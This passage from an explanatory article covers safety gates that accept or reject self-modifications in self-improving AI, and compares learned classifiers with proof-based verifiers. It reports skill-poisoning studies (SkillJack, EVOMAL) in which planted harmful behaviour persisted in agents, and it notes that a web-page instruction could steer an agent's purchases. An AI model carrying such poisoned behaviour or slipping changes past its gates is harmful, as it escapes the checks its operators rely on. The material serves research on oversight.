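# Verification-based and classification-based safety gates for self-improving AI

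## What does a safety gate do, and what are the two ways to build one?

A self-improving AI system repeatedly proposes changes to itself and builds on the ones it adopts. These changes may be to the weights of a neural network, or to the prompts, code, tools and stored memories around a language model, which engineers call its harness. A safety gate is the rule that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect. An early example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.

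Researchers build such gates in two main ways. A classification gate uses a rule learned from labelled examples to predict, from the features of a proposed change, whether it is safe. A verification gate accepts a change only if a proof shows that the changed system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what "safe" means. Scrivens (2026) compared the two in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* and argued that, under fairly broad conditions, only verification lets a system keep improving indefinitely while its total risk stays bounded.

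### The loop

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) divides a self-improving system into a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that generates changes, and a gate.

1. The incumbent, which is the version now in place, works on tasks, and a record of its results goes to the proposer.
2. The proposer generates a candidate, a new version of the system.
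3. The gate evaluates the candidate and returns "accept" or "reject".
4. After an acceptance the candidate becomes the incumbent. After a rejection the old incumbent stays. Either way, the next proposal starts from the result.

The fourth step makes errors here more serious than errors in a single decision. A spam filter doesn't change when it passes one bad message. In the loop, an accepted bad change becomes the starting point for the next round, and Gao and colleagues point out that the loss can persist through the rounds that follow. It can also affect later proposals. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a process in which the current agent writes modifications based on its own failures, so an adopted change alters the agent that writes all later ones. Engineers can often restore an old checkpoint, but *Statistical Gödel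 Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that this may not bring back the resources already spent or the opportunities the system met on another path.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey drawing on 683 papers, describes the general problem as past events becoming future causes. Two of the attack studies it reviews show this happening. In SkillJack, attackers got harmful behaviour written into an agent's reusable skills, and 80% of the attacks made through those skills still worked after the poisoned records that produced the skills were deleted. In EVOMAL, researchers planted eight malicious skills in a library that agents copied from when writing new skills, and later removed them. By the fifth round, one model, Qwen3, was reproducing the planted pattern in 68% of its tasks, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to their baseline at once.

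### Two error rates and a threshold

To score a gate, one needs a standard of truth. Scrivens uses a safety oracle: an expensive check, such as exhaustive simulation, whose verdict counts as the fact of whether a candidate is safe. The gate is a cheaper stand-in for the oracle, and two numbers describe how good a stand-in it is at step n:

- The false acceptance rate, δₙ, is the probability that the gate accepts a candidate, given that the candidate is unsafe.
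- The true acceptance rate, TPRₙ, is the probability that the gate accepts a candidate, given that the candidate is safe.

A good gate has both a low δₙ and a high TPRₙ. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since rejecting everything gives a δₙ of zero and accepting everything gives a TPRₙ of one.

Most classifiers produce a score for each candidate and accept those above a threshold. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe candidates follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres Δ standard deviations apart. Scrivens gives the best true acceptance rate that any classifier can then reach at a given false acceptance rate:

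TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a position on the bell curve into the share of cases below it. With Δ = 1, the formula gives these counts for 100 unsafe and 100 safe candidates:

| Threshold | Unsafe, accepted | Unsafe, rejected | Safe, accepted | Safe, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30 | 70 | 68 | 32 |
| Middle | 10 | 90 | 39 | 61 |
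| Strict | 1 | 99 | 9 | 91 |

The loose threshold has δ = 0.30 and TPR = 0.68. Switching to the strict threshold rejects 29 more unsafe candidates, but also 59 more safe ones. A better classifier reduces this tradeoff by moving the curves further apart. At Δ = 2, the strict threshold would accept 37 safe candidates instead of 9. But bell curves overlap everywhere, however far apart their centres are, so a threshold that accepts no unsafe candidates must reject all the safe ones too.

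A false acceptance rate of 1% may be strict enough for a single decision, but over 1,000 unsafe proposals it lets through 10 on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false acceptances in 1,000 proposals is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000, and the chance of at least one reaches 50% after only 69 proposals. To reduce the expected number to one in 1,000, the gate needs a rate of 0.1%, which in the Δ = 1 example means accepting roughly 2 of every 100 safe candidates. If the loop has no planned end, no constant rate above zero is low enough, because the expected number of false acceptances keeps growing as long as unsafe proposals keep coming.

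### One robot, two gates

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, built both kinds of gate for the same small system. A neural network with 240 weights steers a simulated robot from a start point to a target across a square field with three circular obstacles. The proposer changes the network by adding a small random number to every weight, and about 19% of such changes leave a safe network safe. The specification is that the robot's centre never enters an obstacle. It must hold across the operating domain, which is a fixed list of 100 pairs of start and target points. The oracle checks a network by simulating the robot's journeys, which takes 410 milliseconds per check.

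For the classification gate, Scrivens trained a small neural network on 200 labelled examples. The gate then relied only on this network, which takes a candidate's 240 weights as input and predicts "safe" or "unsafe". Over 500 rounds its average δ was 0.37 and its average TPR 0.42, about the same as accepting 40% of candidates at random. Since unsafe candidates were far more common than safe ones, these rates imply that out of 1,000 proposals the gate would accept about 80 safe changes and 300 unsafe ones. Some papers report the share of accepted changes that are bad, which should not be compared directly with δ because it can be much larger. This was a simple classifier with little training data, so we can't infer from its poor results how well a better one could do.

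The verification gate works from geometry and needs no labelled examples. It starts with one controller that is safe on all 100 routes, and with two numbers:

- The safety margin, m, is how close that controller ever brings the robot to an obstacle. Here it was 0.326 units of distance.
- The Lipschitz constant, L, is a bound on how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the weights. Here it was 44.57.

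If a candidate's weights lie at a distance d from the original weights (the square root of the summed squares of all 240 changes), the path shifts by at most L × d. The gate computes d and accepts the candidate if d is below m/L, which is 0.0073. The shift is then smaller than the margin m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle on any of the 100 routes. This check takes a hundredth of a millisecond and does not require simulating the candidate.

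A gate of this kind is sound, meaning that everything it accepts meets the specification. Its false acceptance rate is therefore zero, whatever mix of candidates the proposer sends. A rejection means only that the proof failed. The random changes described above typically have a length of about 0.155, some twenty times the permitted distance, so the gate would reject almost all of them, including the 19% that are safe. The proposer has to make much smaller changes to get any accepted.

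The argument's reliability also depends on the value of L. Scrivens obtained 44.57 by making about 300 small changes to the controller and multiplying the largest observed effect by 2.5, which gives a cautious estimate but not a proof. He also derived a bound mathematically for a controller of the same size. That bound was about three times as large, which reduced the permitted distance to 0.0021.

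The two gates provide different assurances even when both work as intended. A classification gate comes with an estimate of about how often it will be wrong on candidates like those it was trained and tested on. If the proposer begins to generate a different sort of candidate, that estimate may no longer apply. A verification gate rules out errors, but only relative to its specification and operating domain. The proof doesn't cover a 101st route, and because the specification constrains only the robot's centre, a robot with any width could scrape an obstacle without violating it. Scrivens describes this as the difference between a certificate and a statistical estimate, and grants that both need checking again when the domain changes.

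A third option, the statistical gate, gathers new measurements on each candidate and accepts it only if it passes a test with a stated error probability. In the procedure of Wu and colleagues, the operator freezes the candidate and sets aside part of an overall error allowance for this test. The gate then scores the candidate and the incumbent on the same freshly drawn tasks, and adopts the candidate only if the evidence for it exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. If the portions set aside over the whole run add up to no more than 5%, the probability of ever adopting a change that fails to improve the measured score is also at most 5%. Unlike a classifier, this gate tests the candidate itself rather than relying on its resemblance to earlier ones. Its guarantee is still probabilistic and covers only what the tasks measure.

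### What agents of 2025 and 2026 use

Most working systems use something simpler than any of these. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes the usual practice as overwhelmingly a single heuristic: score the candidate on a small held-out set of tasks and keep it if the score went up. Gao and colleagues call this a greedy gate. It uses measurements, but it is not a statistical gate in the sense above, because its decisions have no stated error probability. It is probably closest to a classification gate whose only feature is the validation score and whose threshold is the incumbent's score.

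The greedy rule can accept edits that break tasks the agent could already do. An edit that fixes nine tasks and breaks eight raises the total by one, so it passes. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents edit a persistent document of instructions to themselves. Depending on the benchmark, accepted edits broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the items that the agent could already solve. A small set of tasks also gives a noisy score, so a bad update can pass by chance. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, an average of 45.59% of the updates that passed a greedy gate were inferior. "Bad" in these studies means worse at the task, which is narrower than dangerous, but the gate's job has the same form in either case.

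Cai and colleagues describe three recent systems that add further checks. MOSS asks the user for approval before deployment and rolls back an update that fails its health checks. HarnessX looks for regressions on tasks solved earlier. Self-Harness accepts a change only if it improves results on at least one of two task sets and worsens them on neither. Such checks catch many harmful changes. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an outside program replayed earlier cases before letting an agent keep a new rule of behaviour. Of the 383 rules it rejected on this evidence, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged behaviour the system was meant to protect. Performance still declined as the agent accumulated rules that had each passed the check.

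The survey by Chen and colleagues argues that a change can be useful without having permission to take effect everywhere, an objection that applies even to better-measured scores. For example, the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more" is an untrusted claim on a web page and a preference when stored in memory, and it can steer many later purchases if written into a workflow. A higher task score doesn't show which of these roles the sentence should have. Chen and colleagues therefore want a gate to check each candidate's source, scope and authority first, then rank only those that pass by usefulness.

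They find that existing controls are strongest at local gating and monitoring, and much weaker at repairing the later effects of a bad change. Proof is even rarer. Of the roughly fifty works in their overview of responses, three are labelled "verification", and the label is used loosely. GLOVE, for instance, checks an agent's memories against its environment. SEVerA, which verifies behaviour before an agent makes it reusable, is the closest of the three to a verification gate.

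## Can a learned classifier keep total risk bounded while accepting improvements for ever?

No constant false acceptance rate is low enough for a loop with no planned end, so a classification gate has to become stricter as the run goes on, and it then accepts fewer and fewer safe candidates. Scrivens showed that if the false acceptance rate falls as a power of the step number, for example as 1/n², then under fairly mild conditions the expected number of safe changes the gate ever accepts is finite. However, a rate that falls a little more slowly than any such power can keep the total risk finite while acceptances continue for ever, though very slowly. In a typical example, a million steps give about 15 acceptances.

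### The dual conditions

Scrivens sets two requirements for a gate that runs for ever, the dual conditions:

- Bounded risk: the sum δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- Unbounded utility: the sum TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The sum of the δₙ is the expected number of false acceptances in the worst case, where every candidate is unsafe. If the sum is finite, then by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the gate will almost surely make only finitely many false acceptances. There could still be several, and an operator would usually want none.

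If the errors at different steps are independent, the probability of never making a false acceptance is the product (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃)…, which is above zero exactly when the sum of the δₙ is finite and no single δₙ equals 1. Scrivens therefore describes a "strictly positive probability" of never passing an unsafe change. If the δₙ add up to B, that probability is at most e^(−B), which is 37% for B = 1 and 0.7% for B = 5. So a system can have "bounded risk" in this sense and still be almost certain to accept something unsafe. To be nearly certain that it won't, the operator needs B to be small as well as finite. With B = 0.01, the chance of any false acceptance is at most 1%.

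That last figure holds even without independence, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For budgets of 1 or more, independence matters. Suppose a single coin flip decides which of two unsafe candidates the gate accepts. Each has a 50% chance of being accepted, so the sum is 1, and the gate is certain to accept one of them.

Statisticians call this kind of budgeting alpha spending, and the statistical gate in the previous section divides its error allowance in a similar way. In *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013), Aharoni and Rosset say the main drawback of alpha spending is a loss of power, meaning that the tests miss more real effects. In a safety gate, this loss means a low true acceptance rate.

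The utility condition is needed because a gate that rejects everything has no risk. The sum of the TPRₙ is the expected number of acceptances if every candidate is safe. In Scrivens's robot example, where about 19% of random changes were safe, the expected number would be about a fifth of that. The condition also ignores how much each accepted change helps. If each one brought half the benefit of the one before, the system could accept infinitely many and still improve by only a finite amount.

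Scrivens replies to this kind of objection that the condition is deliberately weak, so a gate that fails it would also fail any stronger one. A stronger condition might, for example, require the gate to accept at least 5% of safe candidates at every step. For bell curves one standard deviation apart, by the formula in the previous section, such a gate would have a false acceptance rate of at least about 0.4% at every step, so its total risk would be infinite.

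### The bound on a single step

Scrivens's main proof starts with a limit on what any classifier can do at one step. Let P⁺ be the distribution of features among safe candidates and P⁻ the distribution among unsafe ones. Any classifier accepts the candidates whose features fall in some set A. Its true acceptance rate is P⁺(A), the probability that a safe candidate's features fall in A, and its false acceptance rate δ is P⁻(A).

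The proof also uses the likelihood ratio L(x), which is how common the features x are among safe candidates divided by how common they are among unsafe ones. It assumes that any set of features with a positive probability among safe candidates also has a positive probability among unsafe ones.

1. By definition, TPR = ∫_A dP⁺.
2. Multiplying by L converts probabilities under P⁻ into probabilities under P⁺. So TPR = ∫ L · 1_A dP⁻, where 1_A equals 1 inside A and 0 outside it.
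3. Hölder's inequality is a general rule about the integral of a product. For any number α above 1, and with α′ = α/(α − 1), it gives ∫ f·g ≤ (∫ f^α)^(1/α) · (∫ g^α′)^(1/α′) for functions that are never negative.
4. Taking f = L and g = 1_A gives TPR ≤ (∫ L^α dP⁻)^(1/α) · (∫ 1_A^α′ dP⁻)^(1/α′).
5. Since 1 to any power is 1, the last integral is just P⁻(A), which is δ. Its exponent 1/α′ equals (α − 1)/α. Call this β, a number between 0 and 1.
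6. The other factor doesn't depend on A at all. Call it C.

The result is TPR ≤ C · δ^β.

The constant C reflects how different the safe and unsafe candidates look. The standard way to express this is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, survey in detail. The divergence of order α is

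D_α = ln(∫ L^α dP⁻) / (α − 1)

and the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence is the case of order 1. A higher order puts more weight on features that are much more common among safe candidates than among unsafe ones. In this notation C = exp(β · D_α). If the two groups look identical, D_α is zero and C is 1.

The derivation does not depend on how the classifier is built. The bound applies equally to a larger network, a network retrained at every step, and a committee of classifiers that accepts only when all its members agree, since a committee also accepts some set A.

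For the previous section's two bell curves, with separation Δ, D_α = αΔ²/2. Scrivens chooses α = 1 + 2/Δ². With Δ = 1 this makes α = 3, β = 2/3 and C = e, or about 2.72. (An appendix to the theory paper gives C as exp(Δ²/2), which would be 1.65. This is a slip, because at δ = 0.1 it would limit the true acceptance rate to 0.36, and the best classifier reaches 0.39. The paper's own tables use e.) The bound compares with the best possible classifier like this:

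| δ | Best possible TPR | Bound, e · δ^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.126 |
| 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000087 | 0.00027 |

Between the last two rows, δ falls by a factor of 1,000 but the bound falls by only 100. Because β is less than 1, the bound always shrinks more slowly than δ. So a finite sum of δₙ doesn't guarantee a finite sum of TPRₙ unless δₙ also falls quickly enough.

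### Risk that falls as a power of n

Scrivens's Theorem 1 covers schedules in which δₙ is at most c/n^p, for some constant c and some power p above 1. The power must be above 1 for the sum 1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … to be finite.

Putting c/n^p into the single-step bound gives

TPRₙ ≤ C · c^β / n^(pβ)

This is another power of n, so the total is finite if pβ > 1. We can choose α in the proof, and a larger α brings β closer to 1. The condition pβ > 1 holds when α > p/(p − 1), so α must be above 2 when p = 2 and above 11 when p = 1.1. But a large α also makes C large. For Δ = 1 and α = 12, C is about 245, so when p is close to 1 the total can be finite but very large.

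If δₙ = 0.1/n², the total risk is 0.16. With Δ = 1, the bound on total acceptances is e × 0.1^(2/3) × (1 + 1/2^(4/3) + 1/3^(4/3) + …), or about 2.1. The true acceptance rates of the best possible classifier add up to only about 1.2. This is the average number of candidates the gate would accept if the proposer sent only safe ones for ever, with the first step contributing nearly a third of the total.

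Theorem 4 proves the same conclusion by counting. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about hypothesis tests, the best classifier ranks candidates by L and accepts those above a threshold. If a share U of unsafe candidates ranks above a given safe candidate, the gate accepts the safe one at step n only if U is at most δₙ. Under the schedule 0.1/n², n can be at most √(0.1/U). If one unsafe candidate in 1,000 ranks higher, the gate would accept the safe candidate at any of the first ten steps but none after.

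The number of such steps, averaged over all safe candidates, equals the sum of the TPRₙ. In this example the average is at most 1.76, which is tighter than the bound of 2.1. Any schedule that falls to zero eventually excludes every candidate with U above zero. The average time before this happens is what matters, and it is finite for bell curves under a power-law schedule.

The Gaussian case was already known in statistics. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, studied projects that test an ever-growing list of hypotheses, such as an effort to record the effects of switching off genes in 20,000 strains of mice. They wanted to limit the probability of making even one false discovery in an endless sequence of tests. If we treat "this candidate is unsafe" as the hypothesis to be rejected, their expected number of true discoveries is the share of candidates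 that are safe multiplied by the sum of the TPRₙ. They proved that this number is finite for every power-law budget.

Theorem 1 requires the Rényi divergence to be finite for a large enough α. Bell curves of equal width meet this condition, but some other distributions don't. Suppose the scores follow exponential distributions, which have longer tails, and safe candidates score twice as high on average as unsafe ones. The best classifier then has TPR = √δ. With δₙ = 0.1/n², its true acceptance rate is 0.32/n, which sums to infinity. So this classifier keeps total risk bounded while accepting improvements for ever, even with a power-law schedule. The theorem doesn't apply here because p = 2 requires an α above 2, and the divergence is infinite from α = 2 upwards.

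### What a fixed number of steps allows

Real deployments end, so an operator may care more about the next 10,000 steps than about infinity. For N steps and a total risk budget of B, Theorem 5 gives the largest possible sum of true acceptance rates. For bell curves it is

U* = N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

The formula assumes the best classifier at every step and divides the risk budget equally between steps. Equal shares are best because acceptance at each step rises more slowly as the risk allocated to it increases. With Δ = 1 and a budget of 0.02 for two steps, allocating 0.01 to each gives a total TPR of 0.185, while allocating all of it to one step gives 0.146.

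The table shows the ceiling for B = 1, first for Δ = 1 and then for two much smaller separations.

| Steps | Δ = 1 | Δ = 0.09 | Δ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 1.55 | 1.34 |

With a risk budget of Δ = 1, going from 10,000 steps to a million raises the ceiling from about 33 acceptances to 87, assuming every candidate is safe. This budget is generous, because if every candidate were unsafe and the errors were independent, the gate would have about a 63% chance of accepting at least one. With a budget of 0.01, the ceiling for a million steps is about two acceptances.

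The smaller separations are close to those Scrivens measured in three simulated machines: 0.059 for a swimmer, 0.062 for a running robot and 0.091 for a jointed arm. At these values the classifier is hardly better than chance. A gate that ignores the features and accepts at random, with the same budget of 1, has a total of exactly 1 for any number of steps. But the measurements compare only the average features of safe and unsafe candidates, so a classifier that uses other differences might do better than the table suggests.

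Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be good enough for a short run of perhaps 100 steps with a generous budget. The ceiling is more of a problem in longer runs because, for bell curves, it grows roughly as exp(Δ√(2 ln(N/B))), which is slower than any power of N.

That growth rate is specific to bell curves, although the companion study presents it as a "universal bound". The calculation behind it, which multiplies N by the best possible TPR at a false acceptance rate of B/N, also works for other distributions. For the exponential scores described above, it gives √(N·B), which is 1,000 acceptances in a million steps instead of 87.

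### A schedule that meets both conditions

Now let the false acceptance rate be

δₙ = 1/(n ln² n)

starting at n = 3, since at n = 2 the formula gives a value above 1. This falls faster than 1/n but more slowly than 1/n^p for any p above 1, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. The integral test can settle whether each of the two sums is finite. It states that if a positive function decreases steadily, the sum of its values is finite exactly when the area under its curve is finite.

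For the risk, the area is

∫₃^∞ dx/(x ln² x) = 1/ln 3 ≈ 0.91

so the sum of the δₙ is finite. It comes to about 1.07.

For the acceptances, let z = −Φ⁻¹(δₙ), which is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the centre of the unsafe curve. A safe candidate is exp(Δz − Δ²/2) times as likely as an unsafe one to score exactly at the threshold, and the ratio is higher for every score beyond it. Therefore

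TPRₙ ≥ δₙ · exp(Δz − Δ²/2)

From n = 5 onwards, z is at least √(ln n). With Δ = 1, this gives

TPRₙ ≥ 0.6 · e^√(ln n) / (n ln² n)

The exponential in the numerator is always larger than ln n, so it more than cancels one of the two logarithms in the denominator, and TPRₙ is at least 0.6/(n ln n). The integral of 1/(x ln x) is ln(ln x), which grows without limit. The sum of the TPRₙ is therefore infinite, and the gate satisfies both conditions. The same argument works for any Δ above zero, because e^(Δ√(ln n)) eventually exceeds ln n.

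The schedule accepts very few candidates. With Δ = 1 and only safe candidates, adding up the best classifier's rates gives about 5 acceptances in the first 100 steps, 10 in the first 10,000 and 15 in the first million. A gate designed for exactly a million steps could reach 87 with a slightly smaller budget. This gap reflects a tradeoff described by Tian and Ramdas, in which a slowly falling schedule saves more of its budget for later but wastes it if testing stops early.

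Scrivens concedes this exception in the conclusion of the theory paper, which limits the impossibility result to power-law schedules and relies on the finite-step ceiling for slower ones. But the companion study claims more than the proofs establish. It states that "no classifier escapes", describes the theorem as ruling out every classifier when safe and unsafe candidates overlap, and says that power-law schedules include all the practically relevant ones.

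This last claim is hard to defend, because statisticians use the slower schedules. Tian and Ramdas recommend them for greater power, use one with a squared logarithm as the default in their simulations, and prove the inequality that makes the second sum infinite. Duan and colleagues, in *Interactive Martingale Tests for the Global Null* (2019), found that a simple test with error levels falling at this rate is certain to detect a real effect eventually, even if the effects slowly fade. For a safety gate, the equivalent of fading effects would be safe and unsafe candidates becoming harder to tell apart as the system improves.

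No classifier can meet both conditions if the likelihood ratio has an upper limit M, meaning that no set of features is more than M times as common among safe candidates as among unsafe ones. TPRₙ is then at most M·δₙ, so total acceptances can't exceed M·B under any schedule.

If the ratio has no upper limit, as with bell curves, some schedule will always work. One such schedule divides the risk budget into a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and uses each portion over many steps at a very strict threshold. Stricter thresholds allow more safe acceptances per unit of risk, so each portion, however small, yields at least one expected safe acceptance if its threshold is strict enough. Since there are infinitely many portions, the expected number of safe acceptances is infinite, while total risk stays within the budget.

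### The supply of labelled data

All these calculations assume that the gate already has the best possible classifier. A learned gate has to find that classifier using labelled examples, and Scrivens argues in Proposition 2 that it will run out of them.

The argument uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Under the usual guarantee, a classifier trained on m examples from a family of VC dimension d can have a true error rate that exceeds its training error rate by about √(d/m), ignoring logarithms. To shrink this gap to c/n^p at step n, the gate needs roughly d·n^(2p)/c² examples. If the loop produces k new labelled examples at each step, the supply grows only in proportion to n.

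The number of examples the gate needs quickly outgrows the number it has. With d = 11, p = 2 and c = 1, it needs about 110,000 examples by step 10 and 1.1 billion by step 100, but five new labels per step would give it only 50 and 500. Collecting data faster doesn't help much, because the step at which the gate runs short of data grows only as the cube root of k, the number of new labels per step. Scrivens simulated a simple classifier of this size with five labels per step. It was short of data at all 200 steps, and its false acceptance rates added up to 41.

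Proposition 2 probably overstates how many examples are needed. It treats n^(2p) as a minimum, but the learning guarantee behind it only shows that this many are enough, and a classifier could do well with fewer. A less demanding standard is to test only the finished classifier. To be 95% confident that its false acceptance rate is below δ, one needs about 3/δ unsafe test examples and no mistakes on them. For δₙ = 1/n², this is 3n² examples at step n, which still outgrows a linear supply. With 1,000 suitable new examples at every step, the gate would run short after about 333 steps.

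Under the slower schedule, the same check needs 3n ln² n examples, so 1,000 per step would be enough for about 85 million steps. Data shortage is therefore much less of an obstacle to this schedule, the only one that escapes Theorem 1, at least if old examples remain representative of new candidates. An operator could also calculate the threshold from bell curves fitted to a modest sample, but the result would depend on the shape of their far tails, where there are hardly any examples to test it.

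Labels are also slow to produce, since each one requires a run of the safety oracle. At the 410 milliseconds per check in Scrivens's robot example, 1,000 labels take almost seven minutes. An operator who has time for that at every step could instead run the oracle once, on the candidate itself.

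## Does the impossibility result separate classification from verification?

The impossibility result only partly separates classification from verification. The theorems limit gates whose inputs leave out something that matters for safety. A verifier avoids this limit because its input includes all of a candidate's weights, and nothing in the theorems rules out a classifier with the same input avoiding it too. A proof can show which candidates are safe with a certainty that labelled examples rarely provide. The theorems also don't account for how often the proposer produces unsafe candidates. If that share falls fast enough, total risk stays bounded even when the false acceptance rate is constant.

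### Proposition 4

Scrivens sets out the separation in Proposition 4. It keeps the previous section's overlap assumption, that features found among safe candidates also occur among unsafe ones, and makes two main claims:

1. A classifier with δ = 0 also has TPR = 0.
2. Some verification gate has δ = 0 and TPR above 0.

Both proofs are short. For the first, let A be the set of features the classifier accepts. If δ = 0, A has probability zero among unsafe candidates. By the overlap assumption, A also has probability zero among safe candidates, so the classifier accepts nothing safe.

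For the second, Scrivens uses the robot example's verification gate, which accepts any candidate within a fixed distance of the verified controller. Every candidate within that distance is safe, and a random change has some chance of producing one. Scrivens concludes that the gap between the two kinds of gate is "architectural, not a matter of degree".

### The ball is an acceptance region too

There seems to be no published critique of the overlap assumption, so the objection here is an analysis based on the paper's own definitions.

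The gate accepts the set of candidates inside the ball, so we can substitute the ball for A in the first proof. The ball has probability zero among unsafe candidates, so by the overlap assumption it also has probability zero among safe ones, and the gate accepts nothing safe. This contradicts the second claim, unless the two claims are about different inputs.

Scrivens defines a classification gate as one that first reduces the weights to a small number of features, and the overlap assumption is about those features. The ball gate reads the weights directly. Because the safety oracle is deterministic, no setting of the weights is both safe and unsafe, so the safe and unsafe candidates do not overlap in weight space and the assumption fails there. The Rényi divergence is then infinite, and the bound TPR ≤ C · δ^β places no limit on the true positive rate.

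A small example shows how the choice of features creates the overlap. Suppose a candidate has two weights, a and b, each drawn from a standard bell curve, and is safe exactly when a² + b² < 1. About 39% of candidates are safe. A gate that reads only a can't avoid mistakes, because even at a = 0, about 32% of candidates are unsafe. The likelihood ratio never exceeds 3.3, so the limit from the previous section's discussion of schedules caps the gate's total acceptances at 3.3 times its risk budget. A gate that reads both weights, or only the single number a² + b², can avoid mistakes entirely, so having few features is not the problem in itself.

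In the robot example, some of the classifiers used 13 features, such as the overall size of each weight matrix and the mean and spread of all the weights. Shuffling the 48 weights that connect the robot's inputs to the network would leave all 13 unchanged, though it could completely change how the robot steers. None of the 13 measures the distance from the verified controller. A classifier that also used this distance, with a threshold of 0.0073 on it, would make exactly the same decisions as the ball gate.

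Scrivens argues that overlap is unavoidable for two reasons. The first is that if safe and unsafe changes were perfectly separable, a rule marking the safe ones would be an error-free oracle and no gate would be needed. But the framework already assumes such an oracle, and operators still need a gate because the oracle is slow. The second is that every neighbourhood in feature space contains both safe and unsafe candidates. The paper cites an appendix for the full argument, but the appendix doesn't contain it. The claim is plausible for coarse features but false for the full weights, because the ball is a neighbourhood with no unsafe candidates.

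Better information made the difference for a safety shield that Scrivens tested in the companion study. The shield is a gate that rejects candidates if they break a constraint in simulated journeys. With only partial simulations, its false acceptance rates added up to 54 over 200 steps. With full access to the oracle, they added up to 0, while its true acceptance rates still added up to 78.

Some definitions of a classifier include verifiers. In *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, a classifier takes a description of an object and either outputs a label or gives no answer. A gate that accepts when it finds a proof and otherwise gives no answer fits this definition.

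### What a proof adds

Scrivens could concede all this and still have a good reply: the existence of a separating set doesn't tell anyone where it is.

The companion study supports this reply. In ten of its tests, the classifier's inputs included all 240 weights, so Theorem 1 does not apply, but the classifier did badly in every one. One deep network labelled all 1,000 training examples correctly, but its false acceptance rates afterwards added up to 52 and its true acceptance rates to 66. A sample of 1,000 points reveals little about the shape of a boundary in 240 dimensions, and this is a likelier cause of the failures than overlap, which Scrivens blames.

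A classifier would also learn nothing about the ball from ordinary training data, because random changes of the size used to test these classifiers have less than a 1 in 10^260 chance of landing inside it. An operator could sample the ball deliberately, as Scrivens did, and find that all 200 candidates are safe. That result alone shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1.5% of candidates in the ball are unsafe. A valid Lipschitz constant rules out unsafe candidates throughout the ball, including where nobody sampled.

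Suppose a learner has the right feature but no proof. It knows each candidate's distance from the verified controller and accepts any that is closer than the nearest unsafe example so far. If unsafe candidates keep coming from the same distribution, the chance that the next one is the closest yet is 1 in 1,001 after 1,000 examples, and 1 in 10,001 after 10,000. The sum of these chances grows without limit, but slowly, and the learner would make about 14 false acceptances over a million unsafe candidates.

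A more cautious learner could accept only candidates within half the distance of the nearest unsafe example. Once an unsafe example appears within twice the radius of the largest entirely safe ball, this learner accepts no more unsafe candidates, and it always accepts some safe ones. It would therefore meet both dual conditions using only labelled examples and one well-chosen feature. In 240 dimensions, however, such an example could take longer to appear than any real run lasts, and the learner couldn't tell when it had appeared.

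The reply is weaker when the proof depends on an estimate. If L is estimated from samples, like the 44.57 in the robot example, the ball gate is in effect a one-feature classifier with a cautious threshold. Scrivens answers that an estimate of L is an engineering claim that others can test and improve, while a classifier's errors are mathematically unavoidable. But the errors are unavoidable only where the overlap assumption holds.

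Finding proofs can also take a lot of computation. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Proofs and classifiers share another limit. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat reward models, test suites and static analysers as programs that must stop and either accept or reject. They prove that if candidates can be arbitrary programs, no such gate accepts every improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A sound verifier must reject this candidate and so misses an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees return, relative to a bounded score,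 when evaluation has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite. The robot's oracle has such a time limit because it runs simulations of fixed length. The result therefore separates bounded from unbounded evaluation, and both classifiers and verifiers can use either.

The reason for trusting a gate's acceptances is therefore what matters. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) proves that moving a check from one component of an agent to another does not change which tasks the agent can solve acceptably, so calling one component the verifier gives no reason to trust its acceptances. Lu adds that a learned judge's soundness needs a separate argument, which repeated agreement between its verdicts does not provide.

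The blogger harryfloyd accepts Scrivens's conclusion in *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification* and distinguishes verifiers from classifiers by their output. On this account, a verifier produces evidence that others can check, such as a replayable trace, while a classifier gives only a label and a confidence score. Such evidence is useful for audits, and the ball gate provides it, since anyone can recompute the distance. But engineers can also replay a classifier from its saved weights, and the replay will reproduce its mistakes. A trace establishes a candidate's safety only if a sound argument shows, from the trace, that the candidate meets the specification.

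### Exceptions, committees and adaptive gates

Scrivens lists five situations in which the results do not apply or hardly matter:

- Safe and unsafe candidates are perfectly separable in the gate's features.
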